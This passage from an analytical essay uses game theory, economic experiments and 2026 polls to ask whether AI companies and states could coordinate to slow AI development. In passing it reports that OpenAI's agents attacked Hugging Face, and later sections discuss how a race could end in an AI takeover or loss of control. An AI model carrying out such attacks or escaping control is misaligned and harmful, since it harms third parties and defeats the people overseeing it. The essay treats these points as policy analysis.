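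Most people who contribute to a common good do so because they see others contributing or expect them to. Someone who sincerely wants humanity to survive AI might well refuse to be the first to give something up for that goal.

### When the whole group can lose

In these games, a group that contributes nothing only misses out on a gain. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested what happens when a group can lose all its money. Each member of a six-person group started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever money they had left. If it didn't, they lost all of it with a probability they knew from the start.

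With a 90 percent risk of loss, five of ten groups reached the target and the others only just missed it. With a 50 percent risk, one of ten succeeded, and with a 10 percent risk none did. If every player contributed a fair share of €20, the group reached the target and each player took home the remaining €20. If nobody contributed, each player would take home €4 on average at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. So for players who cared only about money, reaching the target left them much better off at the highest risk, made no difference on average at the middle one, and left them worse off at the lowest.

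The successful groups therefore provide little evidence of sacrifice, because their members were buying insurance that was worth the price. Half the groups facing a 90 percent risk failed to buy it, which is more worrying. These groups failed even though they knew exactly how much they needed, and *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* found that cooperation collapses when players don't know where the threshold is.

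The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a later version of the game that distinguished investing for one's own gain from sacrificing for others. Players again had €40 each, but their contributions now paid for a real advertising campaign about climate change. Groups that gave more than half their money earned a €45 bonus per person. When the players received the bonus in cash the next day, most groups reached the target. When the researchers instead spent it on planting trees, which would mainly benefit future generations, no group reached it.

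### A vote that binds everyone

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) reports on a game in which players could not gain by taking less. Five people, called a generation, shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next five people; otherwise, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 percent chance of another. Later players could not reward or punish earlier ones, so someone who took 10 units instead of 20 gave up half of their possible earnings for strangers.

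Sixty-eight percent of the players took 10 units or fewer. But of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four still had a full pool by then. Two had one in the third generation, and none did in the fourth. In most groups, a minority of heavy users had exhausted the resource.

Hauser and colleagues then started 20 new games with a vote. Each of the five members proposed an amount, and all of them received the median proposal. This time all 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

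Voting helps partly because a group needs fewer cooperators to save the pool. Suppose each player has a 68 percent chance of being a cooperator who wants exactly 10 units, and everyone else wants 20. Without a vote, the pool survives only if all five players are cooperators, a chance of about 15 percent. With a vote, three are enough, and the chance rises to 81 percent. Voting also reassured players who feared others would take too much, and the share of cooperators rose to 88 percent. At that rate, about 99 percent of groups have a cooperative majority.

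The vote still worked fairly well when players had to give up more. Each time the researchers lowered the sustainable total by 10 units, the chance of preserving the pool fell by about 15 percentage points. But the vote failed when it bound only three of the five players and let the other two take what they liked. In simulations built from the players' actual decisions, 1.5 percent of pools survived 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound everyone. Hauser and colleagues liken partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which set binding limits for only some countries.

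An institution can therefore replace much of the goodwill that cooperation would otherwise require from everyone. The heavy users didn't need better values or a shared goal, because the other players outvoted them. In a group of five, two members could care nothing for later generations and still give up as much as everyone else. This seriously weakens the premise that people must share a goal before they will reliably make sacrifices for it.

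However, a group with a selfish majority would vote to empty the pool, so some goodwill is still necessary. The researchers also imposed the voting rule, and no player could reject it, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who don't care about the goal would set up such a rule.

### What people say they would pay for the climate

Most people may already be willing to give up some income to help solve at least one global problem. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Weighted by population, 69 percent said yes, and another 6 percent would give a smaller amount. These answers are more generous than Bostrom's guess that half of humanity might do something harmful to save less than 1 percent of a year's income. The share willing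 to give 1 percent ranged from 30 to 93 percent across countries and was a majority in 114 of them. It averaged 78 percent in the poorest fifth of countries and 62 percent in the richest fifth.

People can tell an interviewer they would pay without having to do so, so researchers gave a separate sample of Americans the chance to donate real money to a climate charity. Those who had said they would pay the 1 percent donated 43 percent more than those who had not. This suggests that the answers are some guide to behavior, but it doesn't show that people would keep paying for decades. More recently, the researcher Adrien Fabre told the climate news site Drilled that even in rich countries, a majority of people support global redistribution, knowing they would have to pay for it.

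People also underestimated one another. On average, respondents guessed that 43 percent of their compatriots would pay, when 69 percent were willing to, and the average guess was too low in all 125 countries. For each additional percentage point of compatriots that people expected to contribute, their own probability of contributing was 0.46 points higher. If the expectation causes the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise the share of willing people by about 12 points, to 81 percent. But the causation may partly run the other way, since generous people may assume that others are like them.

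### Polls on slowing AI

Polls about AI rarely mention a sacrifice as concrete as 1 percent of income. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, in which 64 percent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. The question did not mention anything people would have to give up to slow it down.

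Support for a slowdown looks weaker when the question mentions a reason to continue. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) summarises a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from the same month, in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 48 percent wanted to pause development, 31 percent wanted to continue and 22 percent didn't know, so at least 15 percent saw such a risk but did not favour a pause. The question gave AI's potential benefits as the reason to continue, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Respondents were also split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries, according to Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026).

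Support for a ban depends even more on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, who were asked about banning systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. That is close to a conditional ban on superintelligence, but respondents only had to agree or disagree with it, and few people disagree with a precaution that sounds sensible.

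When pollsters name a sacrifice, it is usually the American lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. These polls show more support for restraint than Politico's, perhaps because people find it easier to endorse "stricter rules" or "care" than to accept slowing down.

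In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most American respondents thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down. They could have both only if China slowed down too, and in that respect they resemble the conditional cooperators in Zurich.

Few respondents would notice even the loss of a national lead in their daily lives, and none were asked to accept a lower income or a longer wait for a medicine. People also don't seem to treat the danger as an emergency. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, found that warnings about jobs and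 children had the most potential to mobilise them and warnings about extinction the least. A coalition for slowing AI might therefore consist largely of people who want to protect their own work or families.

These polls all come from the United States, so they can't establish whether people in China or anywhere else would accept a slowdown. Chinese leaders don't have to win competitive elections, but authoritarian governments also pay some attention to what their people will tolerate.

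### Who would pay for a slowdown

Slowing AI could be expensive and still be worth it for purely selfish reasons. The economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that US policymakers are willing to spend to prevent one death. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of dying is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. If the danger from AI falls within the next two decades, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* calculates that spending 5 percent of GDP a year on reducing it could be justified. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. Jones points out in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that this argument doesn't require anyone to think catastrophe is likely.

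By this reasoning, what people give up is insurance for the country as a whole. But some people would give up much more than others, and not everyone would be equally protected.

AI companies would lose the revenue they expected from better models, but they would save the cost of training them. If every company stopped at once, none would lose customers to a more advanced rival. Investors are at greater risk, because they may have bought shares at prices that make sense only if AI keeps improving quickly. Some of those investors are pension funds, so part of the loss would fall on people who never chose to invest in AI. Governments could compensate these groups, since their losses are mostly financial.

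Some workers would gain from a slowdown. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, fears that self-driving trucks will run up and down the highway day and night, according to an Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A slowdown could give a driver like Theusch a few more years of wages. Others would lose, such as electricians who build data centres or people whose work AI would have made easier. In the CBS News poll, more workers expected AI to make their own jobs easier than harder, although they tended to think it would reduce the number of jobs.

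Patients might make the clearest sacrifice. Someone with a year to live gets little protection from a measure that prevents a catastrophe ten years from now, and nobody can make it up to them if a treatment arrives too late. Suppose that slowing AI for a year delays treatments that would have saved 100,000 people. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. If superintelligence would soon have prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the delay would have to lower the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. So people who agree about the danger may still disagree about a slowdown because they expect different benefits from AI. A limit that covered only the most powerful new models, and left existing medical AI alone, would reduce the harm to patients.

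The people who make the sacrifice may also not be those best able to bear it. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that the poor contributed disproportionately to the common target in a collective-risk game. A slowdown in AI development could similarly place a disproportionate burden on poor countries if rich ones already had powerful AI and poor ones were still waiting for it.

### From laboratory groups to states

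Half of the students in Zurich were conditional cooperators, but this does not show that half of all governments are. The players in these experiments decided for themselves with a few dozen euros at stake, whereas a head of government decides for millions of people and may lose office for accepting a worse deal than a rival country got. States also deal with one another for decades, which gives them more chances than anonymous students have to build a reputation or retaliate.

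The general pattern probably applies to governments better than the percentages do. Governments also seem reluctant to make sacrifices that their rivals avoid. According to the Los Angeles Times, President Trump has resisted slowing AI development out of concern that China would gain an advantage. That concern, like the answers developers gave Harari, could be sincere or an excuse to race.

The voting experiment applies most directly within a country. A legislature can bind every AI company in its territory, including those whose owners voted against the law, so a slowdown needs a majority of voters or legislators rather than the goodwill of every developer. Hauser and colleagues also found that, among 128 countries, more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, even after controlling for income, education and several other factors. This is only a correlation, but it fits their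 experiment.

The voting result applies much less well between countries. No world legislature can impose a limit on a major power that rejects it, so any agreement that some major powers stay out of resembles the partial vote that failed. Three players can outvote two, but neither the United States nor China can outvote the other, so each would have to accept the limit for its own reasons.

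## Why people who share a goal can still fail to coordinate

Suppose every company and government able to build dangerous AI sincerely wanted humanity to survive it, and would give something up for that. They could still race out of fear that the others will, like hunters in a stag hunt who settle for hares because they doubt the others will help catch the stag. People with a common goal can also fail because they judge the danger differently, because any one of them can act alone, or because they can't rely on what the others say and promise.

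### Different estimates of the danger

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a toy model from Joe Carlsmith in which a developer has a safety range (the most capable AI it can handle safely) and a capability frontier (the most capable AI it has built). The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Two companies might each have built an AI at level 60 on some scale and promised never to leave their safety range. If one thinks the range extends to 80 and the other thinks it ends at 50, the first will carry on and the second will call it reckless, even though both follow the same rule.

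Views differ this much even among people who have worked at the same company. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic's head, Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei explains neither this belief nor why he would notice in time if it were false. President Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". These people may also have different values, but they could disagree about a slowdown even if their values were the same.

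More evidence should narrow such gaps, though people can interpret the same incident in opposite ways. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei thinks the limited harm makes the attack easy to dismiss, but he wants every leading AI company to act as if its own agents had done it.

Developers could decide in advance what would make them stop. Amodei's November essay proposes capability thresholds that a company may cross only if its safety measures have improved to match. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the essay gives no numbers for these thresholds and would leave a qualified agency to set them. People with different views of the danger could easily support the principle and then disagree about the numbers.

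### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement is more dangerous when any one party can take a step that affects everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of agents who can each take such a step alone. Even if every agent cares only about the common good, if each relies on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best.

Suppose ten well-meaning labs could each switch on a system that would be catastrophic, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one lab proceeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. To reduce that to 10 percent, each lab would need an error rate of about 1 percent.

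Labs hire one another's staff and read the same research, so they may share errors, which would lower this figure, as with the five blocs considered earlier. But there may be far more than ten developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper that applies the curse to AI, cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries. With 72 independent developers, an error rate of 1 percent gives a risk slightly above 50 percent. Several of those programmes dismissed safety concerns altogether, which is a different problem from honest error.

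Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) compares the problem to auctions, where the winner is often whoever most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the first lab to launch is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger. A careful lab can correct for this by considering other labs' judgments. Suppose it starts with a 50 percent probability that a system is safe, and labs judge such systems correctly 90 percent of the time. If it judges the system safe, that probability rises to 90 percent. If it then learns that two equally competent labs independently judged the system unsafe, the probability falls to 10 percent.

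Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, which discourages agents from acting alone. They suggest that agents share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, treat the others' restraint as evidence of their own mistake if they can't talk, or defer to a group decision or an institution even when they disagree with it. If the ten labs launched only when at least six judged the system safe, the chance of a catastrophic launch would fall from 65 percent to about 1 in 7,000. Requiring all ten to agree would lower that chance further, but if each lab also had a 10 percent chance of rejecting a safe system, at least one would veto it 65 percent of the time.

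Critics think the curse is weaker than it looks. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, argues that it afflicts agents who trust their own judgement too much, and that agents who allow for their fallibility largely escape it. That's fair, but safety would then depend on every developer being this humble. Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that even the inventors of the principle concede that history doesn't clearly support it. Abolitionists, for example, defied most people's judgement. The principle makes more sense when a mistake would be irreversible, such as launching an AI that killed everyone.

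### Secrets and promises

The curse can affect people who want exactly the same outcome. Other failures require some conflict of interest, but people who share a goal can easily have conflicting interests. For example, two companies may both want humanity to survive while each wants to be the one that gets rich.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight when war is costly for both. For example, two states might dispute territory worth 100, with the stronger having an 80 percent chance of winning it in a war that would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 70 on average to the stronger state and 10 to the weaker. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 is better for both than war.

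Fearon found two explanations that do not require anyone to be irrational. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The weaker state in the example would get a better deal if it could pass for a stronger one, so its rival can't take its word, and may demand too much. The second is that a state may be unable to bind itself to a deal that both sides prefer. If the deal would make one side much stronger, that side could demand more later, and the other may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

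AI developers who want to slow down together can face both problems. A company whose next model is late because it lacks chips has an incentive to describe the delay as restraint and ask its rivals for something in return. A company that wants to stay ahead may exaggerate how well it can control its systems, so that the limit falls on others. The leading developer might also promise to share the wealth and power from superintelligence if everyone else stops, but once it has superintelligence, nobody may be able to make it keep that promise.

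The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both of Fearon's causes, especially the second, create a significant risk that a state will attack a rival that is about to build superintelligence. The state could attack simply because it doubts that any settlement would last, even if it doesn't hate its rival.

Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a bargain in which the trailing state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it along the way, rather than promising to share them later. If the leader stops sharing, the trailing state can start racing again, and the discoveries it has already received make that threat more credible. In their model, when the rewards for coming first are high, this bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small.

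### Fear in a larger group

Fear gets harder to overcome as the number of parties grows. In the stag hunt with the payoffs given earlier, a party should hold back only if it is more than 75 percent sure that the other will. Suppose that a single racer is enough to remove the benefit of everyone else's restraint, and that each party thinks every other has a 90 percent chance of holding back, independently of the rest. With two parties, 90 percent is above the threshold. With four, each party has to rely on three others, and the chance that all three hold back is 0.9³, or about 73 percent, which is below the threshold. All four would then race, even though each would prefer that they all hold back and thinks that each of the others probably will.

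A company may also race because it thinks its rival doubts its intentions, even if it is certain that the rival's own intentions are good. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI research scientist, compared the situation to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

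### Racing to the precipice

How much the parties care about who wins has mattered little in the discussion so far, but it is central to the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built that model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) to find out what makes teams neglect safety.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Three quantities describe the race:

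- Skill: each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. A high *µ* means that ability matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
- Safety: each team chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- Enmity: *e* measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

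The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

Suppose two teams are racing with *µ* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *s* is the teams' level of precautions and *e* is their enmity, so it gains *ε* × *s* × *e*. But half the time it would have won anyway, and then the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, an average loss of *ε*/2. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = 1/(2*e*). With an enmity of 1, precautions settle at 0.5, and there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the teams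 take full precautions and the risk is zero.

Both teams would gain from an agreement. At an enmity of 1, each gets an average payoff of 0.25 in the race. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, for an average payoff of 0.5.

The risk changes when the teams learn more. These are the chances of disaster for two teams at *µ* = 1, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

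| Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 33% | Close to 0% |

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting precautions, because it would rarely win with them. The stronger team doesn't know how weak its rival is, so it has to cut some of its own precautions to stay ahead. If both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The weaker team can overtake only if it cuts its precautions below the leader's by more than the leader's advantage in skill. With an enmity of 1 and an advantage of 0.3, the leader can take precautions of 0.3 without tempting its rival to overtake. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can take precautions of 0.6, because the rival minds losing less. If the teams are exactly level and know it, neither takes any precautions.

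The bottom row is the most surprising. Two teams with almost no enmity have nearly the same preferences about who wins, yet the risk is still 33 percent if each knows only its own capability. A team might gladly let a careful rival win, but it can't rule out that its rival is weak and careless, and would win if the team took full precautions. So it cuts corners to keep a worse team from getting there first. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk in this model, but it can't make up for not knowing the rival's capability.

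More competitors usually raise the risk too. With an enmity of 0.5 and no information about capability, the risk is 60 percent with five teams and zero with two. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that groups merge, share discoveries and agree on common aims. They also favour research methods that give little advantage to teams that skimp on safety.

The model's simplicity limits how well it applies to real companies. It assumes that the first team wins everything, that all teams dislike one another equally, and that everyone knows exactly how dangerous a given shortcut is, which rules out the disagreements described above. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. If an accident ruined only the company responsible, the others would have less reason to fear losing the race.

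Other work suggests that the model is too optimistic. Its teams can always make their AI safer by going slower, as if the safety methods already existed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, so developers know less about safety when they reach the next one. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. But that paper assumes that states see coming second as infinitely bad, so no finite danger could deter them.

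In the model, information about how capable each team is raises the risk. This is not a reason for AI companies to keep their precautions secret, because a company that can see its rival being careful has less to fear from losing to it. Outside evaluators could in principle confirm a company's precautions without revealing its capabilities.

### The AI companies in 2026

The leading AI companies seem similar to the teams in the model. They say they have similar aims, and the American ones are rarely more than a few months apart and know roughly how close they are. In July 2026 many of their leaders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. Besides Amodei, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that OpenAI had helped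 shape the wording and that a slower pace was in everyone's interest.

On 12 September, Amodei published his call to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all agreed, though WLRN described them as rarely agreeing with one another.

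The companies went on competing. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic did postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which Amodei called a very substantial delay. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is almost half its lead. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models. But Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so rivals can't count on them to last.

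An explicit deal among the companies could conflict with antitrust law, which is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back. Amodei admits that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. By November, lawyers were publishing advice such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practice, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this, but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and encourages others to do the same. He thinks that if Anthropic's practices are still inadequate, getting others to copy them isn't worth a faster race.

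By November Amodei wanted legislation. He proposed that Congress require:

- risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally;
- independent tests, with power for regulators to block training or release;
- outside evaluators inside every frontier company;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors;
- capability thresholds that companies may not cross without better safety.

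A law like this would deal with several of the failures. A regulator that could block a launch would take the decision away from the most optimistic lab, and a company that slowed down would know that its American rivals had to do so too. Amodei argues that voluntary restraint isn't enough because one company that refuses could endanger the public. OpenAI's founders proposed shared limits on capability the same day, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact. But VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Congress had passed nothing in the eleven weeks since the September essay.

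### Whether the companies share the goal they profess

All this assumes that the companies mean what they say. Another interpretation is that they don't share a goal of safety at all, and talk about coordination to make ordinary business look respectable.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve itself. Audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large company can easily absorb but a startup may not be able to. Amodei's proposal would cover only frontier companies, which partly addresses this objection. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, replied that established companies could still write the rules and then shut others out. Safety advocates worry that exempting small models would leave out systems that anyone can download and alter.

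Trump made nearly the opposite complaint. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. The same rules can hardly both ruin the large companies and entrench them, though much would depend on the details.

Some supporters of regulation also distrust the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when he asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may like a rule that keeps everyone where they are. Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry police itself, and that objection would stand even if Amodei were sincere. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but doesn't want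 Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks told the companies they could slow down without asking for anything in return. That's true, and Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down a little on its own. But continued competition doesn't show whether the companies are sincere, because a sincere company might also refuse to do much more alone, for fear of losing its lead to rivals it thinks are less careful. Different companies may well have different motives.

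Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if every country joined. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects that he would not. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence with Senator Bernie Sanders, wants what Amodei rejects. The company heads may sincerely want to slow the race, but they don't all want to stop it, and better coordination alone wouldn't change that.

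## Self-interest in survival as a basis for agreement

The heads of the AI companies disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence, and they would presumably disagree even more about what it should do. Some writers think companies and governments can agree to stop trying to build it anyway, because the people who run them don't want to die.

*Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), addresses a common objection to AI alignment, which is that people disagree about religion, policy, and right and wrong, so it is unclear whose values an AI should have. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would love to have that problem. Nobody yet knows how to put any particular goal into an AI, and they think that whoever builds a superintelligence will get everyone killed. Almost all people agree that this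 would be bad, despite their other disagreements.

They therefore advise world leaders to separate the question of whether to rush ahead with superintelligence, which leaders can act on now, from the question of what to do with it if somebody could build it safely. They think the second question is a trap because it makes superintelligence look like a prize worth racing for. In their view, the builder would decide nothing because the AI would be in charge of the planet.

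Yudkowsky and Soares have an idea called coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would look for what people would agree on if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. They would count every living human, mainly because that is the obvious default for parties who disagree. But they consider the idea a distraction for now, and they don't want to tie humanity's survival to any other goal. This is sensible negotiating advice. If a treaty banning superintelligence also required free elections, the Chinese government would have a reason to refuse it, however much it feared the technology.

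Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work that modern AI builds on, expects governments to recognize that preventing an AI takeover is in everyone's interest. In an interview with GZERO Media (2025), he suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it cares about people, and said countries could agree on this because of that shared interest. He is probably right about research. A country that found such a method would lose little by giving it to a rival, and would no longer have to fear that the rival's AI might escape. Restraint is harder to agree on, because a country that holds back may lose the AI race.

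On this view, countries can cooperate without even sharing a goal. The United States and China each want to survive, and neither has to care about the other as long as the same disaster would destroy both. Their interests are therefore compatible, and whatever each gives up to prevent the disaster is insurance against its own destruction.

Yudkowsky and Soares can ignore the potential benefits of superintelligence because they are almost certain that building it would kill everyone. A government that puts the risk at 2 or 10 percent has to weigh that risk against the benefits, and whether its self-interest favours restraint depends on the size of each.

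### Two selfish states

Suppose two states care only about themselves. Each values winning the race safely at 10, a safe win by its rival at −5, joint restraint at 4 and a catastrophe at −100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The probability of catastrophe is *p* whether one state races or both do.

If its rival holds back, a state that races can expect a payoff of 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*, or 10 − 110*p*. If it holds back too, it gets 4. Holding back is therefore the better response to a restrained rival when *p* is above about 5.5 percent.

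If the rival is racing, a state that holds back can expect −5 − 95*p*, and one that joins the race can expect 2.5 − 102.5*p*. Racing is better by 7.5 × (1 − *p*), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. These are one state's payoffs at two levels of risk:

| | *p* = 2% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 7.8 | −1 |
| Both race | 0.45 | −7.75 |
| It holds back alone | −6.9 | −14.5 |

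The states are in a prisoner's dilemma at 2 percent and an assurance game at 10 percent, even though their values are the same in both columns. Neither state has a self-interested reason to keep its promise at 2 percent, but at 10 percent each benefits from keeping it as long as the other does too.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, uses nearly the same model to answer the commentator Hunter Ash. Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AI, because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, while building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built a superintelligence and controlled it. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only for someone who thinks the risk of doom is well above 50 percent.

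The post replies that the figure depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If joint restraint is worth nothing, the dividing line is at 50 percent only when doom is as bad as winning is good. It drops to 10 percent when doom is 9 times as bad, and to 1 percent when doom is 99 times as bad. In the example above, doom is 10 times as bad, which would put the line at about 9 percent, but it falls to 5.5 percent because the states also benefit from the peaceful present.

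Ash is still right that a state that holds back alone has no good response if its rival succeeds. Racing is therefore still the better response to a rival that races, both above and below the 5.5 percent threshold. Above it, self-interest gives each state a reason to keep an agreement, but only while it is confident enough that the other is keeping it.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think that modest confidence would be enough. They were responding to calls for the United States to race to superintelligence with a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. They accept two assumptions behind those calls: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act mainly to survive. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

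A rival that expected to be at America's mercy would have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. The project would be hard to keep secret because it would need so much energy and equipment. Stealing the technology would let the rival erase the American lead, and a rival that couldn't steal it would be more tempted to attack.

The United States might then lose control of what it had built. An AI able to defeat every other army could probably defeat the American one as well. It would also have to improve extremely fast to get that far ahead, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would be more powerful than Congress, the courts and the army, so the country might lose the democracy it was racing to protect.

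Katzke and Futerman admit that a state could understand all this and still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. A Chinese project would end in either catastrophe or Chinese supremacy. A state that cares only about its own survival counts these as equally bad, so it will choose the 10 percent risk. The physicist Arthur Compton took a different view when scientists wondered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

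Katzke and Futerman argue that joint restraint would remove both risks without requiring states to be so selfless. In their example, the 20 percent measures distrust. If inspections brought it below 10 percent, the same selfish leaders would hold back.

Their illustrative payoffs make joint restraint look easy to achieve. A state gets 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than 11 percent sure that its rival will. They conclude that verification could work even if it is far from perfect, because a state needs less confidence in its rival's restraint the worse a race is compared with joint restraint.

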